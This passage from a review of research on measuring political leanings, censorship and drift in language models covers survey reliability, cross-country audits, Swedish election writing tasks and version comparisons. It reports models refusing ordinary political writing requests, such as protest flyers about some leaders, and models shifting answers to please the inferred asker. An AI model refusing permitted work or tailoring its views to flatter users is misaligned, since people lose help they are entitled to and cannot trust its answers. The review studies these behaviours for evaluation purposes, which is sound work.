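
The study has limits of its own:

- Nine of the twelve models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the 42% failure rate is not an estimate for leading models.
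- Anthropic's interface offers no control over the seed, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a seed deviation of zero by default and its ratios are probably too low.
- GPT-4o's ratios may be too high. Its 30 prompts ran with ordinary random sampling, so σ_prompt already contains some of the noise that σ_seed adds again.
- The "cultural signal" is just the spread between these twelve models, which need not have anything to do with culture. If all the models nearly agreed on a question, even a fairly steady model would get a high ratio.

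A wide spread between models can also hide instability. When asked how justifiable homosexuality is, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its first on 25 of the 29 other prompts, but its ratio was only 0.57 because the models differ so much on this question. The ratio also describes a single answer, and an average over many prompts is much more stable. A high ratio is therefore a bigger problem for a study with one prompt than for Tao and colleagues, who averaged over ten.

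The order of models may be more reliable than their exact positions. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave twenty models scenarios with two defensible courses of action and scored their answers on the same two axes as the cultural map. Changing the role, topic, language or sampling temperature could move scores by more than 20% of the scale, but the models stayed in broadly the same order.

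Testing a survey only by rewording its questions misses some of the noise in the scores. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 13 small models and varied four parts of the prompt without changing its meaning. In most models, changing the task instruction or the symbols labelling the options shifted the answers more than rewording the question or the persona did.

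Survey scores also depend on how the model generates its answers. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, had a small Mistral model reason before answering World Values Survey questions. The mean squared difference between its answers and American averages was 0.188 when it always chose the most probable next word, and 0.022 when it sampled words according to their probabilities. The equivalent figure is 0.009 between the United States and Britain, and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. Depending on the method, the same model can look like a Western country or unlike any country in the comparison.

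### Refusals as missing data

Nguyen and Ahmad could not place two of their twelve models on the map, which requires answers to all ten questions. Llama 3.1-8B refused to rate homosexuality or abortion under any of the 30 prompts. AceGPT-7B, which its developers trained further on Arabic text, refused the question about national pride under all 30.

Scoring a refusal as the middle of the scale would turn it into a moderate opinion, and repeated refusals would look like a perfectly stable answer. Dropping refused questions tends to remove the divisive ones that best separate countries on the map. Rewording a question to avoid refusals may add noise. In an earlier run, Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" to get around AceGPT-7B's refusals. When they returned to the survey's own wording, the question's median noise-to-signal ratio fell from 1.45 to 0.95.

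Refusals can also depend on who seems to be asking. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) put descriptions of invented users before political questions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable answers to only 59% of these prompts, too few for the researchers to include it in that analysis. It failed more often when the user was described as conservative, so an average of its usable answers would also have over-represented its replies to liberals.

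### Answers that depend on who is asking

Some changes to a survey prompt, unlike reversing the options, give a model information about the person asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models the 500 Pew questions that most divide Democrats from Republicans, and changed only how the asker introduced themselves. The table shows how often the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans.

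| Introduction | Share of questions closer to Democrats, range over six models |
| --- | --- |
| None | 70–77% |
| "As a progressive Democrat" | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican" | 14–43% |

The shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left, measured by Wasserstein distance, partly because the models had little room to move further left. When the researchers gave no introduction and asked which answer the asker wanted, the models named the Democratic answer 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that political tests partly measure how models accommodate an imagined questioner. The models usually described this questioner as a researcher or pollster.

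Their own checks limit that conclusion, because introducing the asker as a student, a retiree or an ordinary American moved the answers less than a tenth as far as introducing them as a conservative did. The default score therefore seems to be a reasonable guide to the answers people will get if they don't reveal their politics, but not if they say they are conservative.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues distinguish arbitrary sensitivity, where a new wording changes the answer in no particular direction, from "ideological mimicry", where the answer moves towards the politics the wording suggests. They gave ten models pairs of questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". On average, every model moved towards the side whose term the question used, both in multiple-choice answers and in free text. The average difference was 0.74 points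 on a five-point scale. The terms are not exact synonyms, so a model may also be responding to what each one implies. Stating the user's ideology had a similar effect, with answers to liberals and conservatives differing by 0.61 to 1.48 points. The user's race, gender, age and education had little effect.

These shifts do not cancel out over many questions and models, as noise largely would. Adapting to the asker is therefore a real property of the models, but it describes how their answers change with context rather than a position they hold. A single score cannot capture it, because two versions of a model could give identical default answers while one adapts far more to its users.

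How much a model adapts to an assigned persona depends partly on the model. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven open models take the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 invented people. The test places each set of answers on a chart by economic and social score. The four smaller models covered 14% to 35% of the chart, and the three larger ones covered 37% to 49%. Adding the label "right-authoritarian" to the personas moved every model in the intended direction. Adding "left-libertarian" moved three of the smaller models toward the economic right, which looks more like a failure to understand the label than like adaptation.

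How far a model's answers shift also depends on the cue. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) found that telling a model to take a left-wing or right-wing position had little effect on most models' yes-or-no answers. Showing it a few political questions with answers already filled in had a larger effect. But when they reversed the test questions, so that "yes" became the conservative answer, most models shifted the wrong way, which means the shifts did not reflect a consistent political outlook. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shifted as expected in both versions. Llama 3.3-70B barely moved when given example answers in English, yet it moved a long way when Bernardelle and colleagues named the ideology.

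A study's design can affect how much the choice of model seems to matter. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) gave seven commercial models 12 ideological personas and a neutral baseline. These prompts explained 88% of the variation in economic scores and 93% in social scores, while the choice of model explained less than 3%. They cite a study by Sakhawat and colleagues that kept the persona fixed and varied the wording, in which the choice of model explained more than 90%. Both results can be right, because these shares depend on what the researchers vary, and Bućan and colleagues used personas with opposing political views, each in versions from moderate to radical or hardline.

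Political cues can also come from outside the prompt. In a small qualitative test, *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) gave ChatGPT a user's views on subjects such as abortion and gun rights through its memory and custom instructions. ChatGPT's answers to other questions then followed the politics those views implied. Anyone who tests a chatbot from a personal account may therefore be measuring how it responds to their own history.

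### What a stable answer shows

A survey question that gets the same answer every time is reliable, but it may not measure a value. GPT-4o's rating of homosexuality did not vary across the 30 prompts or the ten seeds. That could reflect a value that also guides its other answers, a standard reply to this question learned in training, or a habit of choosing the end of a scale. Repeating the question cannot show which explanation is correct.

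Researchers can also check whether a model's answers to different questions correlate as people's do. For example, people who want a larger role for religion may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculated such correlations for every pair of questions, across people in the survey and across repeated runs of each model. For the Mistral setup that came closest to American averages, the correlations were at a distance of 1.62 from the American ones, while the distances between countries were 0.64 to 0.95. Even this setup did not reproduce how individual Americans combine their opinions. This matters most to researchers who use repeated runs as stand-ins for individual people, since there is little reason to expect one model's runs to differ as people do.

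Survey answers can also be checked against what a model does elsewhere. Didenko and colleagues cite the STONIC study, where the median rank correlation between a model's questionnaire answers and its free-text responses to situations was only 0.04. Scenarios may give steadier results than questionnaires. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), rewording the prompt changed questionnaire scores by 9.3% on average but decisions in scenarios by only 2.5%.

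### What a survey study should report

Of the 14 earlier tests of models' values that Didenko and colleagues reviewed, only three came with any statistics on reliability. On the evidence above, a survey study should report at least:

- the exact model version, date, prompts, language and sampling settings
- results for several wordings, tones and option orders, which the researchers chose before seeing any answers
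- the spread of repeated answers next to each average (Libovický recommends dozens of samples)
- the noise on each question, with overall results both including and excluding the unreliable ones
- the number of refusals for each question and prompt, kept separate from neutral answers
- results for askers with opposing politics as well as for an asker who reveals nothing
- a comparison with free text or decisions, if the study claims to measure values and not just survey answers

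A study of drift needs all of this for both versions of the model.

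## Comparing what models from different countries write

Most people ask a chatbot who somebody is or have it draft an essay, and seldom ask it to rate abortion on a ten-point scale. For this reason, Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, objects to political tests that force a model to pick from listed answers, and adds that such tests have calibration biases. Buyl and colleagues share the objection and also worry that answers to direct questions are unstable. They note that a questionnaire fixes in advance what counts as a political difference, and that the models they wanted to compare, from eight countries, might not differ along the American left-right line. So they had the models write freely and looked for the differences afterwards.

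### How descriptions of political figures became scores

The final version of their study appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in January 2026, but the answers date from November and December 2024, so the models are now old. The 3,991 people come from Pantheon, a database of historical figures taken from Wikipedia. Everyone on the list was born after 1850, lived past 1920 and had a Wikipedia summary in all six official languages of the United Nations (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish). The list includes every activist, diplomat and political scientist who met these criteria. Politicians and soldiers also had to be somewhat famous, and people in other occupations had to be more famous still. Over a quarter of the people on the list, including the footballer Romelu Lukaku, had no obvious link to politics. Westerners, especially Americans, are over-represented.

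The 61 tags are adapted from the Manifesto Project, which codes what parties promise in their election manifestos. The researchers used GPT-4 to assign tags to each person based on the person's English Wikipedia summary. They spot-checked the results but did not systematically compare the tags with human judgments. They concede that relying on English summaries may give a Western slant to subjective tags such as "involved in corruption".

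They tried several versions of the prompt on 200 people and kept the one with the fewest unusable answers. They dropped an extra question asking for a moral evaluation because it often led to refusals. Models also refused less often when the rating question came in a fresh conversation and attributed the description to "someone".

An OpenAI model then checked each description against Wikipedia, and the researchers discarded those that were badly wrong or missing. Of 307,307 answers, 257,417 passed this and later checks. Some of the discarded answers were refusals. For example, Gemini returned a content-filter error for Jeffrey Epstein, and YandexGPT answered a question about Hunter Biden by pointing to web search results. The scores therefore measure tone only where a model gave a description.

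### Differences by language, region and company

Google's Gemini was far towards progressive pluralism on the chart's first axis, while Jais and Silma, two models built for Arabic, were at the conservative nationalist extreme. Buyl and colleagues interpret the second axis as running from criticism of China to support for a multipolar, free-market world order.

To compare languages, the researchers averaged each tag over all the models prompted in a language and subtracted the overall averages, so the results show only relative favour. In Chinese, the models were more positive about people who support China and very negative about its critics. In Russian, the models were more critical of the West. Results in English, French and Spanish were similar, and relatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and environmentalism.

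Grouping the models by the developer's region gave broadly similar results. The Arab-made models differed most from the rest and were more negative about people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. Chinese models were particularly negative about critics of China, and Russian models relatively favoured people associated with anti-imperialism and nationalisation.

Models from the same country differed too. Among American models prompted in English, Gemini was more favourable to people associated with inclusion and sustainability, and xAI's Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. The Anthropic and OpenAI models were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini. Among Chinese models prompted in Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen was relatively favourable to the United States and Europe, while Baidu's Wenxiaoyan leaned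 towards China and Russia. The researchers suggest that Baidu builds for the domestic market and that Alibaba wants to do well on international leaderboards.

### Separating country, company and language

The claim in the study's title, that models "reflect the ideology of their creators", sounds causal. The data support it better in some comparisons than in others.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes |
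| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese models in Chinese with American models in English | The people described | Country, company, prompt language and training |
| One region's models with another's | The people described | Country, company, training and the mix of prompt languages |
| One prompt language with another | The people described and some of the models | Language and the rest of the models |
| American models with each other, in English | Country and prompt language | Company and training |
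| Chinese models with each other, in Chinese | Country and prompt language | Company and training |

The most striking result, the contrast between Hong Kong opposition politicians and communist leaders, comes from the first row, where everything changes at once. A less obvious problem is that the regional averages cover different languages. YandexGPT answered only in Russian and English, while Claude answered in all six languages, so part of the gap between Russian and Western models could come from this difference. Comparing the regions on English answers alone would remove this explanation, and all 19 models support English.

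Differences between models from the same country are the best evidence that something about the company matters, since neither the country nor the language of the prompt can explain them. But these differences do not show which of the company's choices caused them, and Buyl and colleagues say they did not try to identify the causes. The researchers also did not measure the ideology of the models' builders. A Chinese model's answers may match the official line because the law requires it, whatever its engineers believe.

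Because each model graded its own text, some of these gaps may also come from differences in grading. The German model Teuken, for example, rated texts "very negative" unusually often. Subtracting each model's average corrects for general harshness, but not for a tendency to rate any text about an environmentalist as positive. The researchers decided against a single judge because its ideology would bias the results, and against having every model grade every text because of the cost and complexity. A single judge could, however, give identical texts identical scores. Having several models grade a small shared sample of descriptions would show how much of each gap comes from the grading.

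Buyl and colleagues are more careful in a few places in the published version than in the preprint. They called the scores "moral assessments" in the preprint, but in the published version they describe them as ratings of how positively a text portrays a person, and say that each score combines what a model writes with how it judges the writing. They also add that nobody systematically validated the tags, and that all the queries came from a server in Belgium, which could matter if a company filters answers by location. The main numbers are the same in both versions.

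A newer test separates the effect of language from that of the company more clearly. In *Europe, we have a problem*, Mendès France (2026) asked models offered by European companies about subjects that are sensitive for Beijing, and collected more than 4,400 answers in French, English and Chinese. Mistral Medium, a French company's own model, denied that there were camps in Xinjiang in 69 of 70 answers in Chinese, and in none of ten answers in French and English. Ten answers is a small sample, but chance cannot plausibly explain a difference this large. Because the same model gave both sets of answers, the company's country cannot explain the denials by itself. One possible explanation is that the Chinese text in the training data contains more official material, which a *Nature* study of 37 countries by Waight and colleagues (2026) investigated directly.

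### Refusing, repeating an official line and leaning in tone

A model can serve a government's interests in at least three ways. If a user asks about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, the model might decline to answer, repeat the government's position that the crackdown preserved stability, or describe the killings accurately but give most of the space to the economic growth that followed. The user will notice a refusal and may recognise the official position, but will probably not notice that the emphasis is skewed.

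Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, distinguish "hard censorship" (refusals, error messages and canned denials) from "soft censorship" (the selective omission or downplaying of key facts). Repeating an official line needs its own category, because a model that does so adds a claim as well as leaving things out.

This distinction affects how to read a widely reported result from July 2026. Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026) covered a study by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about online speech. The study, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), compared five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and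 the United States). The word "Western" in the headline simplifies the second group, which includes Japan and Taiwan.

The researchers gave ten models seven kinds of request about four leaders or institutions in each place, and repeated each request five times. They asked in English from an Australian internet address and got 13,524 responses. When asked for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused 14% of the time for the permissive places and 34% for the restrictive ones. The gap varied greatly between models, as these figures for eight of them show.

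| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

The developer's country explains little of the gap, which is about as large for the Chinese company DeepSeek's models as for Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and largest for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4 declined all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, at least once on the grounds that it could not criticise any political leader in this way. But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. The Oversight Board warns that a model's stated reasons do not reliably explain why it refused.

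Requests for opinions produced a different pattern. The models refused 41% of these requests for both groups of places. When they answered, they were more likely to tell users to support the permissive governments than the restrictive ones. Llama 4 Maverick never recommended supporting a restrictive government, although it refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi. But the models were less likely to say there were good reasons to join a protest against a restrictive government, often because of the danger to the protester. The finding behind the headline is therefore about which critical texts the models will write, and it does not show that they favor autocrats.

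Even a careful study can blur these categories. The Oversight Board counted as refusals both a limerick that contained no criticism and an answer that gave both sides without saying yes or no. A flattering poem does fail a user who wants satire, but not in the same way as a reply like "I can't help with that".

Taiwan is the exception in the data. It strongly protects speech, yet Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of requests for critical material about it, compared with an average of 47.5% for the other four permissive places. Taiwan's laws cannot explain this. Models may have learned to be cautious about anything close to Chinese politics, though the study cannot test that. The Board's table on Taiwan lists a 25% refusal rate for Gemini 3 Flash, but the accompanying text reports no refusals by that model. The averages match the text if the table's labels for the Google and DeepSeek models are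 in the wrong order, in which case the 25% belongs to DeepSeek-V3.

### Audits of Chinese models

Several audits in the autumn of 2026 tested how closely Chinese models follow their government's positions. The broadest was *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), from the AI benchmarking company Vals AI. Ozerov gave Chinese, American and other models hundreds of free-response questions about China, some factual and some asking for opinions, and scored the answers from −1 to +1 for "pro-China lean". An answer counts as pro-China if it agrees with official positions, describes the government positively by Western liberal-democratic standards, or sides with government authority.

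The six models at the pro-China end of his ranking of 25 are all Chinese, starting with DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3.8 Max. The rest of the ranking mixes models from different countries. The South Korean Solar Pro 4 and the American Laguna S 2.1 both rank as more pro-China than the Chinese MiMo V2.6 Pro, and Grok 4.7 is at the opposite end. Some Chinese models gave answers that were very critical of China. GLM-5.3 Flash, for example, answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights, and cited the United Nations and journalists.

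Ozerov found that the lean appears mostly in ways other than refusal. DeepSeek's latest model often refuses political questions, but other recent Chinese models rarely do and often endorse official positions instead. An audit that counted only refusals would therefore give some of these models a good score. He also found official terminology in routine tasks that didn't ask for a political view. In some of these tasks, models including OpenAI's latest image model used wording that implies Taiwan is part of China.

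He varied the circumstances of the question as well:

- Most models, American ones included, gave more pro-China answers in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. The differences between languages were much larger for Chinese models.
- Answers were slightly more pro-China in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, than in the Traditional Chinese used in Hong Kong and Taiwan.
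- Some models became more favourable to China when the system prompt placed them inside a company in mainland China instead of one in the United States.
- Chinese models usually showed less of the lean when they ran inside software for coding agents.
- Forcing a yes-or-no answer sometimes changed the results substantially, and models more often reasoned about what answer the test expected.

The system-prompt result is useful because Ozerov changed only the stated location and kept the model and question the same. It suggests that language affects answers partly as a clue to who is asking, in addition to any effect of the training text in that language. The result for yes-or-no answers supports testing models with free text.

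Aleph Alpha, a German language model developer, published a benchmark of 967 sensitive topics on 28 September. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech news report, models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers in only 17% to 41% of cases. In the rest, they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. The percentage of balanced answers doesn't distinguish between these other outcomes, which Ozerov separates. Two models could both score 41% even if one refused in nearly all the remaining cases and the other repeated doctrine, and the second would be more likely to mislead its users.

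CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported in October on research into Qwen, which people have downloaded more than three billion times. According to the report, Qwen did not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong and was "programmed for censorship". The second claim implies intent, but the model's answers alone cannot establish whether Alibaba trained it to avoid the subject or it learned to do so from censored text.

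Some of the auditors also have something to gain. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), a report by the anoni.net community, describes two sets of October measurements by companies that publish modified versions of Qwen. One company, Interpretic AI, measured censorship in Qwen3.8-27B's Chinese answers and released a version with the censorship removed. The report found no outside replication by 1 November. Interpretic AI may well be right, but a company that offers a fixed version of a model has a reason to find serious faults in the original.

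These audits agree that Chinese models often follow official positions on China, and that the language of the question affects the answers. Mendès France counted propaganda or refusals in 47% of the English answers from GLM, while Ozerov got a frank answer on human rights from a model in the same family. The versions and questions may differ, and one frank answer is consistent with a rate of 47%. The audits are also compatible with the finding by Haslett and colleagues that Chinese models resemble Americans on survey questions about personal morality, since a model can answer as Americans do about divorce and still repeat Beijing's position on Taiwan.

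### Swedish election issues

China is easier to audit in one respect because its government publishes an official line that auditors can look for. In an ordinary election, auditors have to compare a model with several competing parties. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) did this for the Swedish election of September 2026. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, opinion pieces and social media posts, and worded each request in neutral, positive and negative forms. Six models produced 148,302 responses, of which 146,350 contained text.

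Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each text on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", with refusals (0.9% overall) kept separate. The researchers had not finished checking these labels against human coders, so the exact numbers could change. The table covers the neutral requests. Its first two columns count the proposals on which at least half of a model's texts matched the column heading.

| Model | Mostly balanced | Mostly one-sided support | Average correlation with other models | Average difference from other models |
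| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT | 77 | 2 | 0.773 | 0.426 |
| Gemini | 43 | 27 | 0.823 | 0.236 |
| Claude | 31 | 21 | 0.822 | 0.238 |
| Mistral | 22 | 31 | 0.786 | 0.256 |
| DeepSeek | 11 | 38 | 0.807 | 0.257 |
| Grok | 9 | 50 | 0.627 | 0.354 |

Chalmers University of Technology's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), presents Grok as the one model that stood out. Grok does stand out in the correlations, which show whether two models rank the proposals in a similar order. But GPT is further from the other models than Grok is by average difference, because it often wrote balanced text where they took a side.

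Grok's answers differed from those of the other five models in a conservative direction. On requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, Grok scored +1.22 on a scale from −2 to +2, while the others averaged −0.03. Its answers opposed introducing a third legal gender (−0.46, compared with +0.83 for the others) and strongly supported repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+1.92, compared with +0.79). A tendency to agree with any proposal cannot explain these two gender results, because Grok's answers were more conservative than the others' both when they opposed a proposal and when they supported one.

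Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, links the pattern to Elon Musk's stated wish for Grok to be closer to his own views. This is the clearest case here of a model sharing its creator's known outlook, but the study did not examine how xAI trained the model. In late 2024, Buyl and colleagues had found that the Anthropic and OpenAI models were similar to Grok. The two studies' methods differ too much to show whether Grok has since moved away from the others.

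### Where to put the neutral point

The press release puts five models in the "middle-ground", a description that depends on how the researchers calculated each model's position. They scored a text +2 if it only supported a proposal, 0 if it was balanced and −2 if it only opposed the proposal. A model's position on a proposal is its average score over 77 tasks, leaving out refusals. Grok scored −0.46 on a third legal gender, with 12 texts mostly or wholly in favour, 25 balanced and 37 mostly or wholly against. A model could score zero by always writing balanced texts, or by writing half its texts strongly for a proposal and half strongly against it, in which case a user would nearly always get a one-sided answer.

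The requests labelled neutral may not be neutral either. Bruinsma and colleagues give the example of a request for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which invites support. No model wrote mainly opposing texts about any proposal under these requests, and the researchers accept that the wording may be part of the reason. Wording that encourages agreement affects all six models, so it distorts comparisons between models less than comparisons with parties.

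The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, though for Grok they were practically tied with the centre-right Moderates. After correction for the number of comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. The measure also makes balanced writing look closest to whichever party gives the mildest answers, whatever that party stands for. Parties can score only −2, −1, +1 or +2 on a proposal, and the distance is the average gap between the party's score and the model's. A model that always wrote perfectly balanced text would score 0, which is 2 points from a party that completely agrees or disagrees with every proposal but only 1 point from a party that always answers mildly. Correlating each model's scores with each party's would help to separate real agreement from mildness.

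What counts as the political centre also depends on the country. Bruinsma and colleagues note that in an American study with similar writing tasks, all the models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. They suggest that the results differ because Swedish politics is generally further left on taxes and welfare. The same paragraph in favour of public health care could count as left-wing in an American study and moderate in a Swedish one.

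Buyl and colleagues report only relative scores, which avoids choosing a neutral point but makes the sample average serve as one. Qwen looks favourable to the West compared with other Chinese models, but could look quite different next to American ones. Ozerov uses a fixed scale on which mixed answers score zero, and lets readers choose whether refusals count as 0, count as +1 or are excluded. This choice can reverse a result. For example, a model that gives 40 critical answers, 20 pro-China answers and 40 refusals scores −0.20 if refusals count as 0, +0.20 if they count as +1, and −0.33 if they are excluded.

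Aleph Alpha's standard of a balanced answer suits questions on which reasonable people disagree better than it suits questions of fact. For example, GLM's "Yes" on human rights is a critical answer on Ozerov's scale, and a judge looking for balance might mark it down for not giving Beijing's side.

Some comparisons can be made without defining a neutral point. The Oversight Board compared how willing each model was to write a flyer about one leader and about another, so it never had to decide what a fair flyer would say. Factual errors, such as denying that the Xinjiang camps exist, can also be identified without a neutral point. But auditors still have to choose which facts to ask about, and those who ask only about Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Taiwan will not find what a model leaves out about the United States or France.

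## Measuring change over versions, summaries and conversations

Grok stood out from the other models on Swedish election issues in 2026, but that result doesn't show whether its answers had changed over time. To look for drift, researchers have compared earlier and later versions of a model, a text with the model's summary of it, and earlier and later turns of a conversation.

### The same questions for successive versions

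The most direct method is to ask an older and a newer model the same questions. In *Same Model, Different Politics?*, a working paper from the Universidad Torcuato Di Tella in Buenos Aires, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave three OpenAI models the official English and Spanish versions of the Political Compass Test. Of its 62 statements, 18 count towards an economic score and 43 towards a social one. Each model answered three times in each of six roles, one neutral and five from Argentine politics, such as a Peronist. In the table, lower scores are further left on the economic axis and more libertarian on the social axis.

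| Model | Economic, English | Economic, Spanish | Social, English | Social, Spanish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | −2.77 | −1.72 | −4.15 | −4.24 |
| GPT-4o | −1.86 | −2.15 | −4.57 | −4.90 |
| GPT-5.2 | −3.65 | −3.34 | −5.20 | −5.77 |

On economics, GPT-4o is 0.90 points to the right of GPT-3.5 in English but 0.43 points to the left in Spanish, so the direction of the measured drift depends on the language of the test. In both languages, GPT-5.2 is further left than GPT-4o, and each version is more libertarian than the one before.

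For each model, Levy Yeyati and colleagues subtracted the English score from the Spanish one, keeping the role and questions the same. They compared the result with the average gap between the three models in English, which most studies would interpret as drift. In Spanish, GPT-3.5 moved to the right by 1.05 points, or 88% of the average economic gap. GPT-4o moved to the left by 24% of the gap and GPT-5.2 to the right by 27%, though this last shift could be due to chance. On the social axis, GPT-5.2 became more libertarian in Spanish by 81% of the average gap. In French, GPT-3.5 moved by more than two points on each axis, which is more than the gap between any two of the models in English.

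The measured drift between versions depends on the language of the test. GPT-3.5 scored further right in Spanish than in English, while GPT-4o scored further left, and the difference between those shifts (1.33 points) is larger than the whole change between the two models in English. If Spanish had shifted all three models equally, the changes between versions would have been the same in both languages.

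The researchers also compared GPT-5.2 with Mistral Large and a Qwen model. Qwen scored 0.59 points further right and 0.38 points less libertarian in Spanish than in English, but the language had no detectable average effect on Mistral. Qwen was more libertarian than GPT-5.2 in English and less libertarian than GPT-5.2 in Spanish. The study labels its Qwen model as the latest, but it used Qwen 2.5 72B, which dates from 2024.

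The averages can obscure changes in a model's default answers, because only one of the six roles is neutral. Mistral's average economic shift in Spanish was 0.13 points to the right, but in the neutral role it moved 1.75 points to the left. The average could also change between versions because a model plays a Peronist differently, even if its default answers stay the same. The Spanish questionnaire may also differ slightly in meaning from the English one, and the researchers say they cannot separate the effect of any such difference from the models' behaviour.

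Longer series can show whether a change continues. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) summarises two. Cen and colleagues tested twelve models nearly every day around the 2024 US election. The answers changed gradually at some times and suddenly at others, and only some of the sudden changes coincided with known updates. Nogueira and colleagues queried ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude every week for 36 weeks and found more hedging and a small drift to the right, often when a new version came out. The hedging makes the drift harder to interpret, because if a left-leaning model gives more noncommittal answers, its average moves towards the centre and looks like a shift to the right, even if its remaining opinions are the same.

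Scores can also rise and fall without any trend. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) measured how consistently successive models treat pairs of politically opposed prompts. OpenAI's scores rose from 40.4% for GPT-4o to 64.7% for GPT-5, fell to 43.0% for GPT-5.2 and rose again to 57.2% for GPT-5.5. Someone who tested only GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 would have found almost no change. These scores measure consistency, so they do not show which side a model favours.

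### Changes that can imitate drift

Companies update models without changing their names, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Vasilyev's own experiment shows how this can mislead. He put the same questions to five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026, through the ordinary chat interfaces. The chatbots rated 40 actions of recent US presidents from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country. His measure of drift over d days is:

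drift(d) = average of | score on day t + d − score on day t |

The average covers all the actions, all the starting days t and both daily runs. Because the formula ignores the sign of each difference, it measures how much the answers changed but not in which direction. The result is above zero even for an unchanged model, because its answers vary between runs. Two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points. Runs on consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more, probably because Vasilyev changed the order of the actions each day. The consecutive-day difference is therefore the fairer baseline. After 25 days, the difference was only slightly above that baseline for four of the five configurations.

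Mistral was the exception. Its drift rose from 0.67 to about 1.0, mostly because the company moved the account to a new interface on 27 September. The model's average absolute score fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and its stated confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5. At first, the main visible sign of the move was a renamed menu option.

Claude Opus 5 changed without any visible sign. On five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, its scores for all four administrations moved towards zero, and they returned to normal on the day of the release. Vasilyev does not know why. A researcher who tested Opus 5 on one of those days and again in October would have concluded that it had become more opinionated.

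Kaplan recommends a *null test*, in which researchers sample the same model twice and check that the difference is about zero. Its purpose is similar to that of the noise-to-signal ratio for surveys. Few studies of drift report anything like it. The closest example Kaplan found is by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and also reported how often repeated answers from the same version differed (2.8% and 7.0%). But two samples taken minutes apart would not have revealed the Opus episode, so a null test for a commercial chatbot should cover several days.

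Changes in refusals can also look like changes in opinion. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July, using the same conversations about abortion with users of different political identities. The two releases differed in which users they answered. The study leaves refusals out of its average stance, so the average can change when a model starts answering another group of users, even if its answers to everyone else stay the same. Nobody can repeat the comparison with more questions, because Grok 3 is no longer available.

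Researchers can also create apparent drift by changing the questions. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that models' answers shift with the political slant of a question's wording, so an updated questionnaire with newer terms could change the scores of an unchanged model. Results also depend on the type of question. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), models were closer to left-wing parties on a Swiss questionnaire about political principles, but closer to the centre-right on actual referendum proposals. One explanation in the paper is that left-wing parties more often favour change, while some models reject more proposals of every kind once the trade-offs are explicit. If so, a new version that was only more cautious about change would seem to have moved to the right.

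### From a source text to its summary

A model can also change the values in a text it summarises. Rebecca Johnson and colleagues studied this in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, using outputs they collected from a base-model version of GPT-3 in 2021 and re-examined for a journal article in 2026.

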